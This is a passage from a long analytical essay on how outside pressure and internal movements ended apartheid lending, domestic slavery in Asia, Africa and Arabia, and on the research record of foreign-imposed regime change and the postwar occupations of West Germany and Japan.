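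But the foreign campaign also had some effect. In the spring of 1985, before the emergency, New York City decided to withdraw its investments from banks that lent to the South African government. Hosmer calls this decision instrumental in reducing American loans. By early 1986 several American banks had announced that they would not lend until apartheid ended. Barclays, which had resisted campaigners for years, then refused to provide new money without an end to "institutionalised racial discrimination".

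The banks' earlier behaviour suggests that the campaign would not have been enough by itself. When lending to the South African government first became embarrassing, banks lent more to private companies and South African banks, which could pass the money on to the government. They started to withdraw from the private sector only after the uprising began. Recession and heavy short-term borrowing had made the country fragile, and the campaign put pressure on banks to leave, but the uprising best explains why the crisis came in 1985.

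Without the uprising, most of the banks would probably have kept lending, and Congress might not have overridden Reagan's veto. The government had largely contained the unrest by 1988 and could have lasted several more years if it had not lost foreign capital. The official sanctions made much less difference, since most of the capital that was going to leave had started leaving before they were imposed.

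The alliance view fits this sequence better than its rivals, although few of the bankers were allies of the ANC. They stopped lending because black South Africans had made it too risky to lend to the country under apartheid.

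## Domestic slavery: abolition in law and in practice

Apartheid consisted largely of laws, so parliament could end much of it by repealing them. Domestic slavery was harder to end this way because it also rested on custom and on slaves having nowhere else to go. The term refers to slavery within households and local economies, including farm work, as distinct from the ocean trade. Doulton (2010), in *The Royal Navy's anti-slavery campaign in the western Indian Ocean, c. 1860-1890*, dates the navy's sustained campaign off East Africa from 1858. Warships could seize slave boats but could not help people enslaved in households inland, so outside powers needed laws on land to reach them.

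### Withdrawing legal recognition

In May 1843 an American abolitionist newspaper printed part of a new Indian law, in The Liberator's *Slavery Abolished in India*. The headline went much too far. Act V of 1843, which applied to the territories of the East India Company, had four provisions:

1. No official could sell a person as a slave to recover a debt or unpaid revenue.
2. No court would enforce a claim to own someone.
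3. No one could take away a person's property on the ground that he was a slave.
4. Anything that was a crime against a free person was also a crime against a slave.

Under the Act, magistrates would no longer bring back runaway slaves at their owners' request. But owners did not have to release anyone, and nobody had to tell slaves that they could leave. It was not a crime to trade in slaves or to hold someone as a slave against his will until a new penal code made it one in 1860.

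Closing the courts to claims over slaves suited the government, which owed owners no compensation because it had taken no property from them, and did not have to police millions of households. Masters could still go to court over debts. According to the encyclopedia article *Indian Slavery Act, 1843*, large numbers of former slaves moved into permanent debt bondage, which the British regulated rather than abolished.

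### Northern Nigeria

Britain used the same method in Northern Nigeria, which it conquered between 1897 and 1903. Most of the territory had belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim empire that *Slow Death for Slavery* (Lovejoy and Hogendorn, 1993) describes as one of the largest slave societies in modern history. Frederick Lugard, the first high commissioner, declared that children born after March 1901 were free and that courts would no longer recognise slavery. Lovejoy and Hogendorn trace his policy back through Zanzibar to India, Burma, Ceylon and Hong Kong.

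Adult slaves could now leave in principle, but land policy and the courts limited their movement unless someone had paid for their freedom or their master had let them work on their own account. Lovejoy and Hogendorn list three payments that a slave might face. He owed taxes to the state for the first time. To earn the cash for them, he often had to work independently, which meant paying his master a fee called *murgu*. If he wanted to be free, he also had to raise his own ransom. Many slaves never managed to, and final abolition came only in 1936.

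The British had justified the conquest partly by the caliphate's slave raids, so their tolerance of slavery afterwards looks hypocritical. They tolerated it mainly because they had very few officials and so governed through the existing Muslim aristocracy, a system called indirect rule. *Concubinage and the status of women slaves in early colonial Northern Nigeria*, by Lovejoy, explains that they deposed individual opponents but kept the aristocracy and increased many of its powers. These aristocrats owned a great many slaves. Officials also worried that a sudden exodus of slaves would ruin the harvest and fill the towns with hungry people. Lovejoy finds that British rule did not improve the condition of female slaves, particularly concubines.

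The conquest suppressed large-scale raiding and spared many people from capture, which supports the case for external coercion. But an outside power is free of slave owners' influence only while it can govern without them.

### Zanzibar

The sultans of Zanzibar, an island state that grew cloves with slave labour, signed a series of treaties against the slave trade under British pressure. In 1873 Britain threatened Sultan Barghash with a blockade. Wahab's *Emancipation and Post-emancipation in Zanzibar* quotes his complaint that "a spear is held at each of my eyes", one by Britain and the other by his slave-owning subjects. He signed the treaty and closed the slave market.

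His brother Ali was more willing. Liebst (2024), in *The Sultans of Zanzibar and the Abolition of Slavery in East Africa*, finds that Ali played a large part in writing the August 1890 decree that banned all sales of slaves and let slaves buy their freedom. He also proposed cutting the 30% clove tax so that planters could afford to pay wages, but Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, advised dropping the idea.

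Liebst calls the decree essentially a dead letter. Three days after Ali issued it, armed men tore it down from the custom house. Within three weeks his envoy in Mombasa, on the mainland, announced that masters need not accept a slave's money. The governor of the British company that ran that coast had been reluctant to publish the decree, pleading that "we must not withhold justice from the owner". The English text used "slave" throughout, while most of the Arabic text used a word closer to "servant", which may have left out plantation workers.

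In 1896 the Royal Navy bombarded the palace in Zanzibar to drive out a prince who had claimed the throne against British wishes. Britain installed Hamoud bin Muhammad, who signed a new decree in April 1897. District courts would no longer enforce an owner's rights, so a slave could claim his freedom in court. He then had to pay rent if he lived on someone else's land, and he risked being declared a vagrant if he could not show a home and a livelihood. Concubines had to stay unless they could prove cruelty. Zanzibar compensated owners from its own revenue.

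A week later, the New Zealand Herald's *Slavery in Zanzibar* reported the liberation of 140,000 slaves. Wahab's figures suggest a much slower process. Owners received about £38,900 between 1897 and 1899, at roughly 40 to 60 rupees a slave. At 15 rupees to the pound, this would cover between 9,700 and 14,600 people. The number freed was higher, because some slaves left without any claim for compensation, but it was far below 140,000 in a week.

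Liebst regards Zanzibar's 1897 decree as highly effective, and notes that it came with a complete reform of the courts. An 1890 decree by a fairly willing sultan had failed because hardly anyone would enforce it. In this case, at least, British control of the courts mattered more than the ruler's willingness.

### Ethiopia and the League of Nations

Ethiopia was still independent in the 1920s, and its regent, Ras Tafari (later Emperor Haile Selassie), wanted it to join the League of Nations. Slavery was the main objection to its membership, which the League granted in September 1923. An edict that year made slave trading punishable by death, and a much longer law followed in 1924.

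*Abolitionist Decrees in Ethiopia* (Merid and Meckelburg, 2024) examines the text of the 1924 law. Under its first article, slaves would "remain in the hands of their masters", on the grounds that they might become thieves and bandits if they all went free at once. Owners could no longer sell slaves or give them away, and slaves would generally go free seven years after their owner died. If a slave ran away, the government held him for up to eight days so that his owner could claim him. The law was weaker than the Indian law of 1843, under which the courts refused to help the owner.

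The League had more leverage over Ethiopia before admitting it than afterwards. It kept asking questions, and a British adviser reported that the department responsible for ending slavery had failed because members of the regional elites were corrupt and took part in slave raids.

Merid and Meckelburg object to treating the Ethiopian laws as only reactions to Europe. An Ethiopian king had banned the sale of Christian slaves in the sixteenth century, and later emperors used antislavery laws to bring provincial governors under control. Some owners also freed slaves voluntarily. One nobleman, Ras Desta, freed 500 at once and offered them paid work. Ethiopians did have their own motives for reform, but the League best explains why two laws appeared within about a year.

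Italy then used slavery as an excuse to conquer Ethiopia. It invaded in 1935, and in April 1936 Marshal Badoglio declared slavery abolished in three northern regions. The occupation halted Ethiopia's own programme. British-led forces restored Haile Selassie in 1941, and in 1942 he abolished the legal status of slavery, with penalties for slaveholding that included death.

### Tunisia and the Muslim case against slavery

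Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunisia, abolished slavery in January 1846, two years before France freed the slaves in its own colonies and 35 years before it occupied Tunisia. He had already banned the export of slaves, closed the slave market in Tunis and declared that slaves' children would be born free. Now he sent notaries to three shrines to write a certificate of freedom for any slave who asked for one.

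He justified this in a letter to the council of religious scholars, which van der Haven (2006), in *The Bey, the mufti and the scattered pearls*, translates. The argument went like this:

1. Islamic law permits slavery, but it encourages owners to free their slaves.
2. It does not allow Muslims to enslave other Muslims. Islam had reached the slaves' homelands centuries earlier, so their owners probably had no right to them.
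3. It forbids owners to harm their slaves, and most owners in Tunisia treated them badly.
4. People should give up something permitted if it is likely to lead them into something forbidden.
5. Abolition also served the state, because slaves would stop seeking protection from non-Muslim officials.

The two leading jurists agreed. One replied that he had already freed his own slaves.

Other Muslims went further, and the historian William Clarence-Smith collected many of their arguments in *Islam and the Abolition of Slavery* (2006). Sayyid Ahmad Khan, an Indian reformer, argued that the Quran's instruction to release or ransom prisoners of war ruled out any new enslavement. Such arguments are good evidence that antislavery was not foreign to Islam, but they do not show that rulers acted on these beliefs. Clarence-Smith thinks that Hamoud of Zanzibar signed the 1897 decree out of conviction,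 since he had owned no slaves before he came to power. Liebst replies that a prince could use the slaves in the palace, and that Hamoud's only contribution to the drafting was to insist on excluding concubines.

Montana (2024, *Ahmad Bey's 1846 Istiftāʾ*) thinks the fifth argument was Ahmad Bey's real motive. France had seized neighbouring Algiers in 1830, and he feared losing his autonomy. Runaway slaves gave European consuls an excuse to interfere, which abolition removed. One visitor estimated that the British consulate had freed more than 1,000 in one year. In 1842 the Austrian consul demanded to deal directly with a runaway's owner, and the bey answered that the man was his subject and that he alone would settle the matter.

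Tunisia therefore fits the reform-from-within view less well than its early abolition of slavery suggests. The slaves who fled to the consulates turned a domestic custom into a diplomatic problem, so the case is closer to the alliance view.

The reform also depended on one man. Ahmad Bey's successor refused to recognise the decree, and in 1858 he ordered slaves for himself from Bornu, south of the Sahara. Traders kept bringing slaves into Tunisia until the late 1880s, and a second decree, with punishments, followed under French rule in 1890. Chamtouri adds in *Between chains and light* that freed people, especially women, remained economically tied to their former masters. Mill expected freedom given by foreigners to fail because the people had not fought for it, and a local ruler's decree can fail for the same reason.

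### Slaves who left

In the spring of 1905, slaves began leaving their owners in Banamba, a trading town in what is now Mali. Many remembered the villages where raiders had captured them, and French conquest had made it much safer to go home. French officials first tried to broker an agreement between slaves and owners, but when the departures resumed in 1906, they let people go. The movement then spread through the region, as Richard Roberts and Martin Klein describe in the standard account, published in 1980. Across French West Africa, hundreds of thousands of people probably left their owners over the next few years.

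France had told its colonial courts in 1903 to stop recognising slavery, much as Britain did in Nigeria. In December 1905 it also banned new enslavement and the trade in people, but it did not order owners to free the slaves they had. The difference at Banamba was that slaves had homes to return to and officials eventually stopped obstructing them. French conquest made the exodus possible, but the slaves ended their own slavery before the French had any plan to end it.

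The government of German East Africa never abolished slavery. Salvatory Nyanto and Felicitas Becker, whose research appears in ESCLH's *Special issue African Legal Abolitions* (2024), found that slaves in western Tanzania obtained their freedom through public declarations before witnesses. The declarations drew on local traditions of oath-taking, and owners and officials came to accept them, although no German or later British law provided for them.

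Rossi (2024), in *The Abolition of Slavery in Africa's Legal Histories*, concludes that Africans who had experienced slavery were the most radical supporters of abolition. Free reformers were often more cautious. On the Gold Coast, now Ghana, educated Fante people had developed their own case against slavery before Britain abolished it there in 1874, but they opposed the British law, partly because it gave owners no compensation.

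### The Gulf, Saudi Arabia and Oman

Britain controlled the foreign relations of the small Gulf states but long avoided banning slavery in them. Its agents gave certificates of freedom to runaways who reached them. Bahrain abolished slavery in 1937, Qatar in 1952, and the sheikhdoms that later became the United Arab Emirates in 1963. By then the pearl industry, which had used many slaves as divers, had collapsed, and oil money could pay for wages and compensation. Economic change probably did as much as British pressure to end slavery there.

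In 1936 Saudi Arabia banned the import of slaves by sea, and in return Britain stopped freeing runaways who reached its legation in Jeddah. Slavery inside the country remained legal until November 1962, when Crown Prince Faisal abolished it as part of a ten-point reform programme. He had met President Kennedy the month before, and the United States was urging him to modernise. But Faisal faced a more urgent threat from the revolution in neighbouring Yemen, where army officers had overthrown the monarchy in September with Egyptian support. Egyptian propaganda was also attacking the Saudi royal family as backward slave owners. There is no sign that Washington made a threat over slavery, so fear of revolution explains the date better than coercion does.

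Oman abolished slavery in 1970, after Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father with British help. The old sultan had kept slaves at his palace, and the rebels fighting him in the province of Dhofar had already declared slavery abolished in the areas they held. British help made the coup possible, but Britain gave it to gain a more capable ally against the rebels, not to end slavery. British support had also helped keep the old sultan in power for decades.

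### Mauritania

Mauritania, a former French colony in the western Sahara, abolished slavery by decree in 1981, later than any other country. The decree promised compensation to owners but set no punishment for keeping slaves. A 2007 law made slavery a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A 2015 law doubled the maximum sentence and provided for special courts.

Pressure for these laws came from inside and outside Mauritania. In 1978 a group of Haratin, who are mostly descendants of slaves, founded the movement El Hor ("the free man"). It organised protests over the sale of a woman in 1980, and the government announced abolition a few months later. Biram Dah Abeid, an antislavery campaigner whom the authorities have jailed several times, came second in the presidential elections of 2014, 2019 and 2024. The United States withdrew trade benefits in 2019, partly over hereditary slavery,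 and restored them in 2024.

Nobody knows how many slaves remain in Mauritania. The best-known estimates, from the human rights group Walk Free's Global Slavery Index, were about 156,000 in 2014, 43,000 in 2016, 90,000 in 2018 and 149,000 in 2023. Slavery can't have fallen by nearly three-quarters in two years and then more than tripled, so much of the change must come from differences in method. Walk Free combines surveys with a statistical model of risk, and its definition of modern slavery includes forced marriage and other kinds of forced labour, so its figures don't measure how many Mauritanians are slaves by birth.

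Mauritania's government maintains that only the after-effects of slavery remain, such as poverty and discrimination. Tomoya Obokata, then the UN's special rapporteur on contemporary slavery, visited in 2022 and found real progress, but concluded that some people were still living in slavery.

Court records are not a good measure either. The first conviction under the 2007 law came in 2011, when a man received two years for enslaving two young brothers. In 2018 a special court imposed sentences of ten and twenty years, but convictions have remained rare. A slave who depends on his owner's family for food and shelter usually has to leave them before he can safely complain.

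## How often does imposed regime change succeed?

Britain obtained its 1897 decree against slavery in Zanzibar from a sultan it had installed by force, but one case can't show how often this works. Political scientists have counted what they call foreign-imposed regime changes, in which one state removes another's government, usually by force. Most of them ask whether the target country became a democracy rather than whether it gave up a cruel practice. Their results are still the best evidence on how often outsiders achieve anything lasting by overthrowing a government.

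### What researchers count

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined 70 twentieth-century regime changes. As Peceny (2014) explains in *Article Review 26*, they count only "the forcible or coerced removal of the effective leader of one state" by another state's government, and the target must remain formally sovereign. Italy's annexation of Ethiopia in 1936 therefore would not qualify.

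At a minimum, success means that the old leader falls. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke found that open American operations during the Cold War achieved this 66% of the time and covert ones 39%, according to a survey of the research by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Monten and Downes study only countries whose leader did fall, and ask whether these became more democratic and whether any became stable democracies. Because they leave out failed attempts, a government still deciding whether to intervene faces worse odds than their results suggest.

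A country may become more democratic after an intervention for unrelated reasons. Researchers deal with this by matching. Suppose a foreign army overthrows the government of a poor, ethnically divided country that has never held free elections. The researcher finds similar countries that nobody invaded and compares how democratic they are some years later. Matching works only for measured characteristics. If interveners pick countries that are already falling apart in ways the data do not capture, the comparison will make intervention look worse than it is.

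In the unmatched data, Peceny notes, efforts to build democratic institutions are strongly associated with more democracy. But among matched countries the association is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this strong up to one time in ten.

### When democracy followed

Monten and Downes found that imposed regime change produced little democratic gain on average. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships, and American interventions did no better than those by other democracies. Of the 28 American cases in their data, only three led to a lasting democracy, according to the Cato Institute.

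The worst results came from replacing a leader and leaving the rest of the system alone. The Belfer Center policy brief *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* cites Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, where American-backed coups led to dictatorships under the Shah and Augusto Pinochet. A leader who owes his position to foreigners often has few supporters at home, so he has good reason to avoid a free election.

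Interveners did better when they sponsored elections and built new institutions, but only in favourable conditions, such as when the country was relatively rich, had few ethnic divisions or had been a democracy before. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic diversity. France, Belgium and the Netherlands also became democracies again in 1945, but the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had overthrown, so these cases are weak evidence of whether outsiders can create a democracy.

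James Dobbins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, instead attribute the successes after 1945 mainly to the time, manpower and money that the occupiers committed. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a great power is more willing to pay for a long occupation of an industrial country that it wants as an ally. But twenty years of effort were not enough in Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

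### The installed leader's two masters

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examines about 120 cases of imposed regime change from 1816 to 2008. He finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely, and that it does not reduce the likelihood of later conflict between the intervening and target states.

Part of his explanation is that an installed leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and his own people, who usually want different things. The patron put him in power and may be all that keeps him there. His countrymen may overthrow him if he sides with the patron, and the patron may abandon or remove him if he sides with them. Sultan Barghash of Zanzibar complained of having a spear at each eye when he was in much the same position.

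Guatemala shows how imposed regime change can lead to war. The United States backed a coup there in 1954, and the new rulers reversed a popular land reform. Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, who became president a few years later, let the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country for the Bay of Pigs invasion. This angered many army officers and contributed to a revolt in November 1960. The civil war that followed lasted more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people.

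Downes also blames the collapse of defeated armies, which sends thousands of armed men home with a grievance and no job. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) reports that Downes thinks the Iraqi army had already disintegrated when the United States disbanded it in 2003. Many people trace the insurgency to that decision, but he thinks it only worsened an existing problem. He doubts that better planning could remove such dangers.

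In an essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, Downes writes that more than 40% of targets of regime change have a civil war within ten years. This figure alone does not show how much regime change adds to the risk. In a study of civil wars since 1920, cited by E-International Relations, Goran Peic and Dan Reiter found that civil war was eight times more likely when a regime change followed a war between states.

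The political scientist James Lee Ray thinks Downes should have chosen his control variables more carefully. For instance, if an invasion wrecks the economy and the resulting poverty leads to civil war, holding poverty constant would make regime change look less harmful than it is.

### Why interveners prefer compliant governments

The low success rate may also reflect what interveners want. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) argue in *Intervention and Democracy* that leaders who intervene abroad want to stay in office, so they need results that please their supporters at home, such as help against terrorists or a steady supply of oil. An elected government in the target country has to please its own voters, who may want the opposite, so a friendly autocrat is a safer choice even for the leader of a democracy.

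According to a Hoover Institution article, the United States intervened more than 35 times in developing countries after the Second World War, and a full democracy emerged within ten years in only one of them, Colombia. But that count includes small actions such as flyovers and advisory missions, which nobody would expect to create a democracy. The article's comparison with neighbouring countries is more informative. The neighbours generally made more democratic progress over the following decade than the countries where the United States intervened.

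Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008), in *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy*, used declassified records to study secret operations as well as invasions. In their data on 127 countries, the CIA helped install leaders in 24 and the Soviet secret services in 16. They estimate that an American or Soviet intervention reduced democracy by about 33% over the next five years. They controlled for how democratic each country was at the time, and used other statistical methods to account for the possibility that superpowers intervened where they expected democracy to decline anyway.

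These results fit the theory well, although Cold War interventions are a poor test of what a government could do if it really wanted to spread democracy. Peceny notes that several democracies in Monten and Downes's data tried seriously to build democratic institutions, which Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would not have predicted.

Interveners often fail to get compliance from the governments they install. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them. A new ruler who wants to prove he is not a puppet sometimes has to defy his patron.

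### More favourable findings

Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig are more optimistic about one group of cases. They find that strongly democratic governments imposed by outsiders are more likely to last than weakly democratic ones. This suggests that interveners should not settle for a weak democracy, but it is little help in estimating their chances of establishing a strong one, which is the hardest stage.

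Easterly and colleagues summarise other work, from 1997 and 2004, which found that military interventions by democracies led to democratic reform in the short term but instability in the long term. Researchers who measure outcomes after only a few years may therefore count some interventions as successes that later fail.

Peceny objects that Monten and Downes leave out interventions that changed a political system without deposing the country's leader. In El Salvador in the 1980s, the United States pushed an allied government towards freer elections. In Bosnia, foreign military intervention led to the peace settlement of 1995, and several countries have become stable democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. Including these cases would make intervention look more successful. But Monten and Downes also leave out failures, such as American support for rebels in Angola who lost their war,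 and Peceny suspects that the omissions roughly cancel out.

The classification of the cases is open to argument. William Nomikos reclassified some of the regime changes as attempts to impose democracy and reanalysed the data. Nomikos, Downes and Monten then debated the findings in *Correspondence* (2013).

### Easy targets, poor prospects

Monten and Downes point out that the states that are easiest to overthrow are usually poor and weak, which also makes them the least likely to become democracies. Any average success rate therefore depends partly on which countries interveners target. Suppose that democracy takes hold after 60% of regime changes in rich, united countries but only 5% in poor, divided ones. If interveners overthrew the governments of ten rich countries and 60 poor ones, they would succeed in nine of 70 cases, or 13%. With 60 rich countries and ten poor ones, the same methods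 would succeed about half the time.

We therefore cannot infer from a low average what force can do in favourable conditions. But a high success rate in rich countries would not prove much by itself, because such countries often become democratic without an invasion. We would need to know how many of them would have stayed dictatorships without one. Most of the well-known successes also come from a single war.

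Bueno de Mesquita and Downs are less convinced that conditions in the target country explain the failures. They found little evidence that poverty or lack of democratic experience was to blame, and thought success was unlikely even in the best conditions. If they are right, choosing better targets would not help much unless interveners also had different goals.

A reply to Downes in the Boston Review argues that governments usually turn to regime change when they already regard the target's behaviour as intolerable, so critics of regime change must also show that leaving the regime in place would be better. A 10% chance of success might justify an attempt to stop a massacre, but not an attempt to win a trade dispute.

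### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over two days later, and his party still leads the National Assembly. According to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026), she had promised elections by late November but had not set a date. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that the US State Department expects her to leave the presidency in 2027. According to Rey Maté's *Sin elecciones a la vista* (2026), the US government considers the country unready for a vote.

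Rodríguez is a clear example of a leader who has to satisfy both a foreign power and her own country. She took office with President Trump's approval but insists that Venezuelans make the decisions. In a speech reported in la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026), she said that some people thought she was giving up too much and others that she was moving too slowly. Opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile in October and called the transition irreversible. So far, though, Venezuela has a new leader and much of the old system, the combination with the worst record in Monten and Downes's data.

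The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the war would open the way for an uprising, although his vice-president later described its purpose as ending Iran's nuclear programme. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) reports that the regime survived, the opposition became more divided and repression grew harsher. Mojtaba has not appeared in public, and Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* names six men, mostly current or former military commanders, who now make the main decisions.

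Less than a year is too short to judge either case, since researchers normally look at results after five or ten years.

### What democracy scores leave out

An intervention can fail to produce a democracy and still end a terrible practice. Qaboos bin Said, who abolished slavery in Oman after his British-backed coup, ruled as an absolute monarch for almost fifty years. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, installed a dependent government and then fought the Khmer Rouge for a decade. Downes correctly cites this as an example of regime change leading to civil war, but the invasion also ended Pol Pot's rule, under which well over a million people had died. Both interventions changed the victims' lives, although neither had a mainly moral motive.

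A compliant ruler may hinder democracy and still be useful to an outside power that wants a practice banned. A parliament of slave owners in Zanzibar would probably have refused the decree that Hamoud signed. But the outside power has to care about the practice. One that mainly wants oil or military bases will use its influence to get those.

The research on regime change is more worrying for enforcing a ban on an entrenched practice than for enacting one. A ruler who answers to both a foreign patron and his own public has a reason to stop enforcing the ban once the patron stops paying attention. If civil war breaks out, there may be no courts or police to enforce it.

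## Why reforms held in occupied West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the usual counterexamples to the poor average record of imposed regime change. Allied armies occupied both countries in 1945, and both have been stable democracies since they regained their independence. But local politicians dropped some of the Allied reforms within a few years and kept others for good. Comparing the reforms they dropped with those they kept shows more about what made reforms last than the countries' overall success does.

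### Denazification

The Allies wanted to remove Nazis from positions of influence in Germany, a policy called denazification. The Americans were the most ambitious. In the American zone, people who wanted a responsible job had to answer 131 questions about their past, and from March 1946 every adult had to register. German tribunals then placed suspects in one of five categories, from "major offender" to "exonerated".

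The tribunals had far too many cases. They dealt with roughly 950,000 people, classed about half of them as "followers", who usually paid a fine, and put fewer than 3% in the two most serious categories. The accused collected testimonials, which Germans called *Persilscheine* after a brand of washing powder, from priests and neighbours. Tribunals also tended to take the simple cases first, so many minor party members paid fines early while worse offenders waited until the Americans had lost interest. Edelstein notes in *Occupational Hazards* (2004), a study of military occupations, that the Allies had abandoned the process by 1949 because they urgently needed to rebuild Germany for the Cold War.

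Former Nazis soon returned to office. In 1951 the West German parliament gave most civil servants who had lost their posts in 1945 a right to return. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nazi race laws, ran the chancellor's office from 1953 to 1963. Historians later commissioned by the justice ministry found that 77% of its senior officials in 1957 had belonged to the Nazi party.

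### The Basic Law

Germans had much more say over their constitution than the Japanese had over theirs. In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the heads of the West German states to call a constituent assembly. They required a democratic and federal system that protected individual rights, and kept the power to reject the result. The state parliaments sent 65 delegates to Bonn, and the delegates passed the Basic Law in May 1949. The governors had objected to giving the central government too much control over taxes, but accepted a compromise.

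Within these limits, the delegates were mainly trying to avoid repeating the failure of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. Weimar's parliament could remove a chancellor without agreeing on a successor, so the Basic Law requires parliament to elect the new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one. The equality clause also came from Germans. Elisabeth Selbert, one of only four women in the assembly, proposed the words "men and women have equal rights". The assembly's main committee rejected them at first and accepted them only after women across the western zones sent in protests.

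### Attitudes in Germany

The American military government regularly asked Germans in its zone and in Berlin whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. German History in Documents and Images' *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism* gives these results:

| Date | Good idea, badly carried out | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
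| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

After more than two years of occupation, Nazism was therefore no less popular by this measure than at the start. Support was highest among people under 30, at 68%. The figures are rough, because some respondents may have been thinking of full employment rather than persecution, and others may have hidden their opinions from an occupying army. But hostility to the Americans does not explain them very well, because in German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion*, about 55% did not regard the occupation as a humiliation, and 35% did.

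Later polls show that West German opinion changed slowly. In 1951 the Allensbach institute asked when in the century Germany had been best off. About 42% chose the Nazi years before the war and 2% chose the present. The share choosing the present rose to about 42% by 1959 and about 80% by 1970. In 1955 almost half of West Germans agreed that Hitler would have been one of Germany's greatest statesmen if not for the war. In 1967, 18 years after the Basic Law took effect, about a third still did.

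Some of the change happened because older people died. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. The 1930s figure was more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s.

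Someone born in 1935 left Nazi schooling at ten and was 61 at the first survey, so these antisemitic attitudes had survived fifty years of democracy, taboo and teaching about the Holocaust. People born in the 1920s also held more hostile views on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical had died in the war. Indoctrination worked best where it matched older prejudices. Nearly 8% of people were committed antisemites in the third of districts where antisemitic parties had won the most votes before 1914, compared with just over 2% in the third where they had won the fewest.

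Heavier pressure from the occupiers may also have been less effective. An earlier analysis, *Hatred transformed* (Voth and Voigtländer, 2012), found much less antisemitism in the former British zone than in the American one, even after controlling for pre-1945 differences. The British had concentrated on major perpetrators, and Germans thought their approach fairer. The Americans had punished many low-ranking officials and made citizens visit concentration camps, which caused resentment.

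This is suggestive, but there were only a few zones, and they differed in many ways. The American zone included Bavaria, where antisemitism is now especially common in some districts. In August 1947, however, Bavarians were less likely than others in the American surveys to call Nazism a good idea. Opinions about Nazism and about Jews evidently did not always go together, and we can't tell how Bavarians would have answered the later questions in 1945.

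### Fritz Bauer and the Auschwitz trials

Most West Germans in the 1950s wanted to leave the Nazi past alone. The best-known exception was Fritz Bauer, a Jewish Social Democrat and former judge. The Nazis had imprisoned him in 1933, and he later escaped to Denmark and Sweden. He returned in 1949 and became chief prosecutor of the state of Hesse in 1956.

In 1959 a journalist sent Bauer documents a survivor had kept about shootings at Auschwitz. Bauer persuaded the federal court to give Frankfurt jurisdiction over crimes at the camp, and his office spent more than four years preparing a case. The trial opened in December 1963 with 22 defendants, and the court heard more than 350 witnesses, including over 200 survivors. In August 1965 it convicted 17 of the 20 men still on trial and sentenced six of them to life in prison.

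The prosecutors used ordinary German murder law, which required them to connect each defendant with particular killings. Bauer wanted the court to treat the whole camp as a single crime in which everyone who worked there had taken part, but the judges refused. Many defendants therefore received short sentences as accessories. Even so, newspapers reported the testimony for twenty months, and a generation too young to have served Hitler learned in detail what their parents' colleagues and neighbours had done.

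West German courts tried Nazi crimes without orders from any occupying power. The Allies had ended their own prosecutions years before the mid-1960s, when polls found that most West Germans wanted the German trials to stop too. Parliament nevertheless extended the time limit for prosecuting murder in 1965 and 1969, and abolished it in 1979.

Bauer did need help from abroad when German officials obstructed him. He learned in 1957 that Adolf Eichmann, a chief organiser of the Holocaust, was living in Argentina, and he secretly told Israel because he feared that someone in the West German government would warn Eichmann. His use of a foreign government to get around his own resembles Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern.

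### Japan's constitution

The Japanese constitution was much closer to being foreign-made. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, told Prime Minister Shidehara Kijuro to liberalise the constitution of 1889. Shidehara gave the task to a committee, and on 1 February 1946 the Mainichi newspaper published one of its drafts. That draft (Constitutional Investigation Committee, 1946) would have kept Japan a monarchy whose emperor "exercises the rights of sovereignty".

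MacArthur decided that his own staff should write a constitution instead. Gibney (1996), in *Six Days to Reinvent Japan*, writes that the job went to a group of young Americans. Their section met on 4 February. According to the National Diet Library, they completed the draft on 12 February and gave it to the Japanese government the next day. Under this draft, the people were sovereign, the emperor was only a symbol, and Japan gave up war. An American general warned the ministers that if they refused the draft, MacArthur might put it directly to the voters. The cabinet in effect accepted it on 22 February.

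Japanese people influenced the text of the constitution. A private group of Japanese scholars and journalists had already completed a draft based on popular sovereignty in December 1945, and the American staff studied it. Japanese officials rewrote the American draft in March 1946, as the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)* explains, and won a second chamber of parliament. Members of parliament later added a right to a minimum standard of living.

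The Japanese public probably agreed with the Americans more than the cabinet did. In a Mainichi survey of 2,000 educated people in May 1946, 85% approved of the emperor's new role and 70% approved of the clause renouncing war. So although MacArthur overruled the Japanese government, most Japanese people may have supported the changes.

### Votes for women

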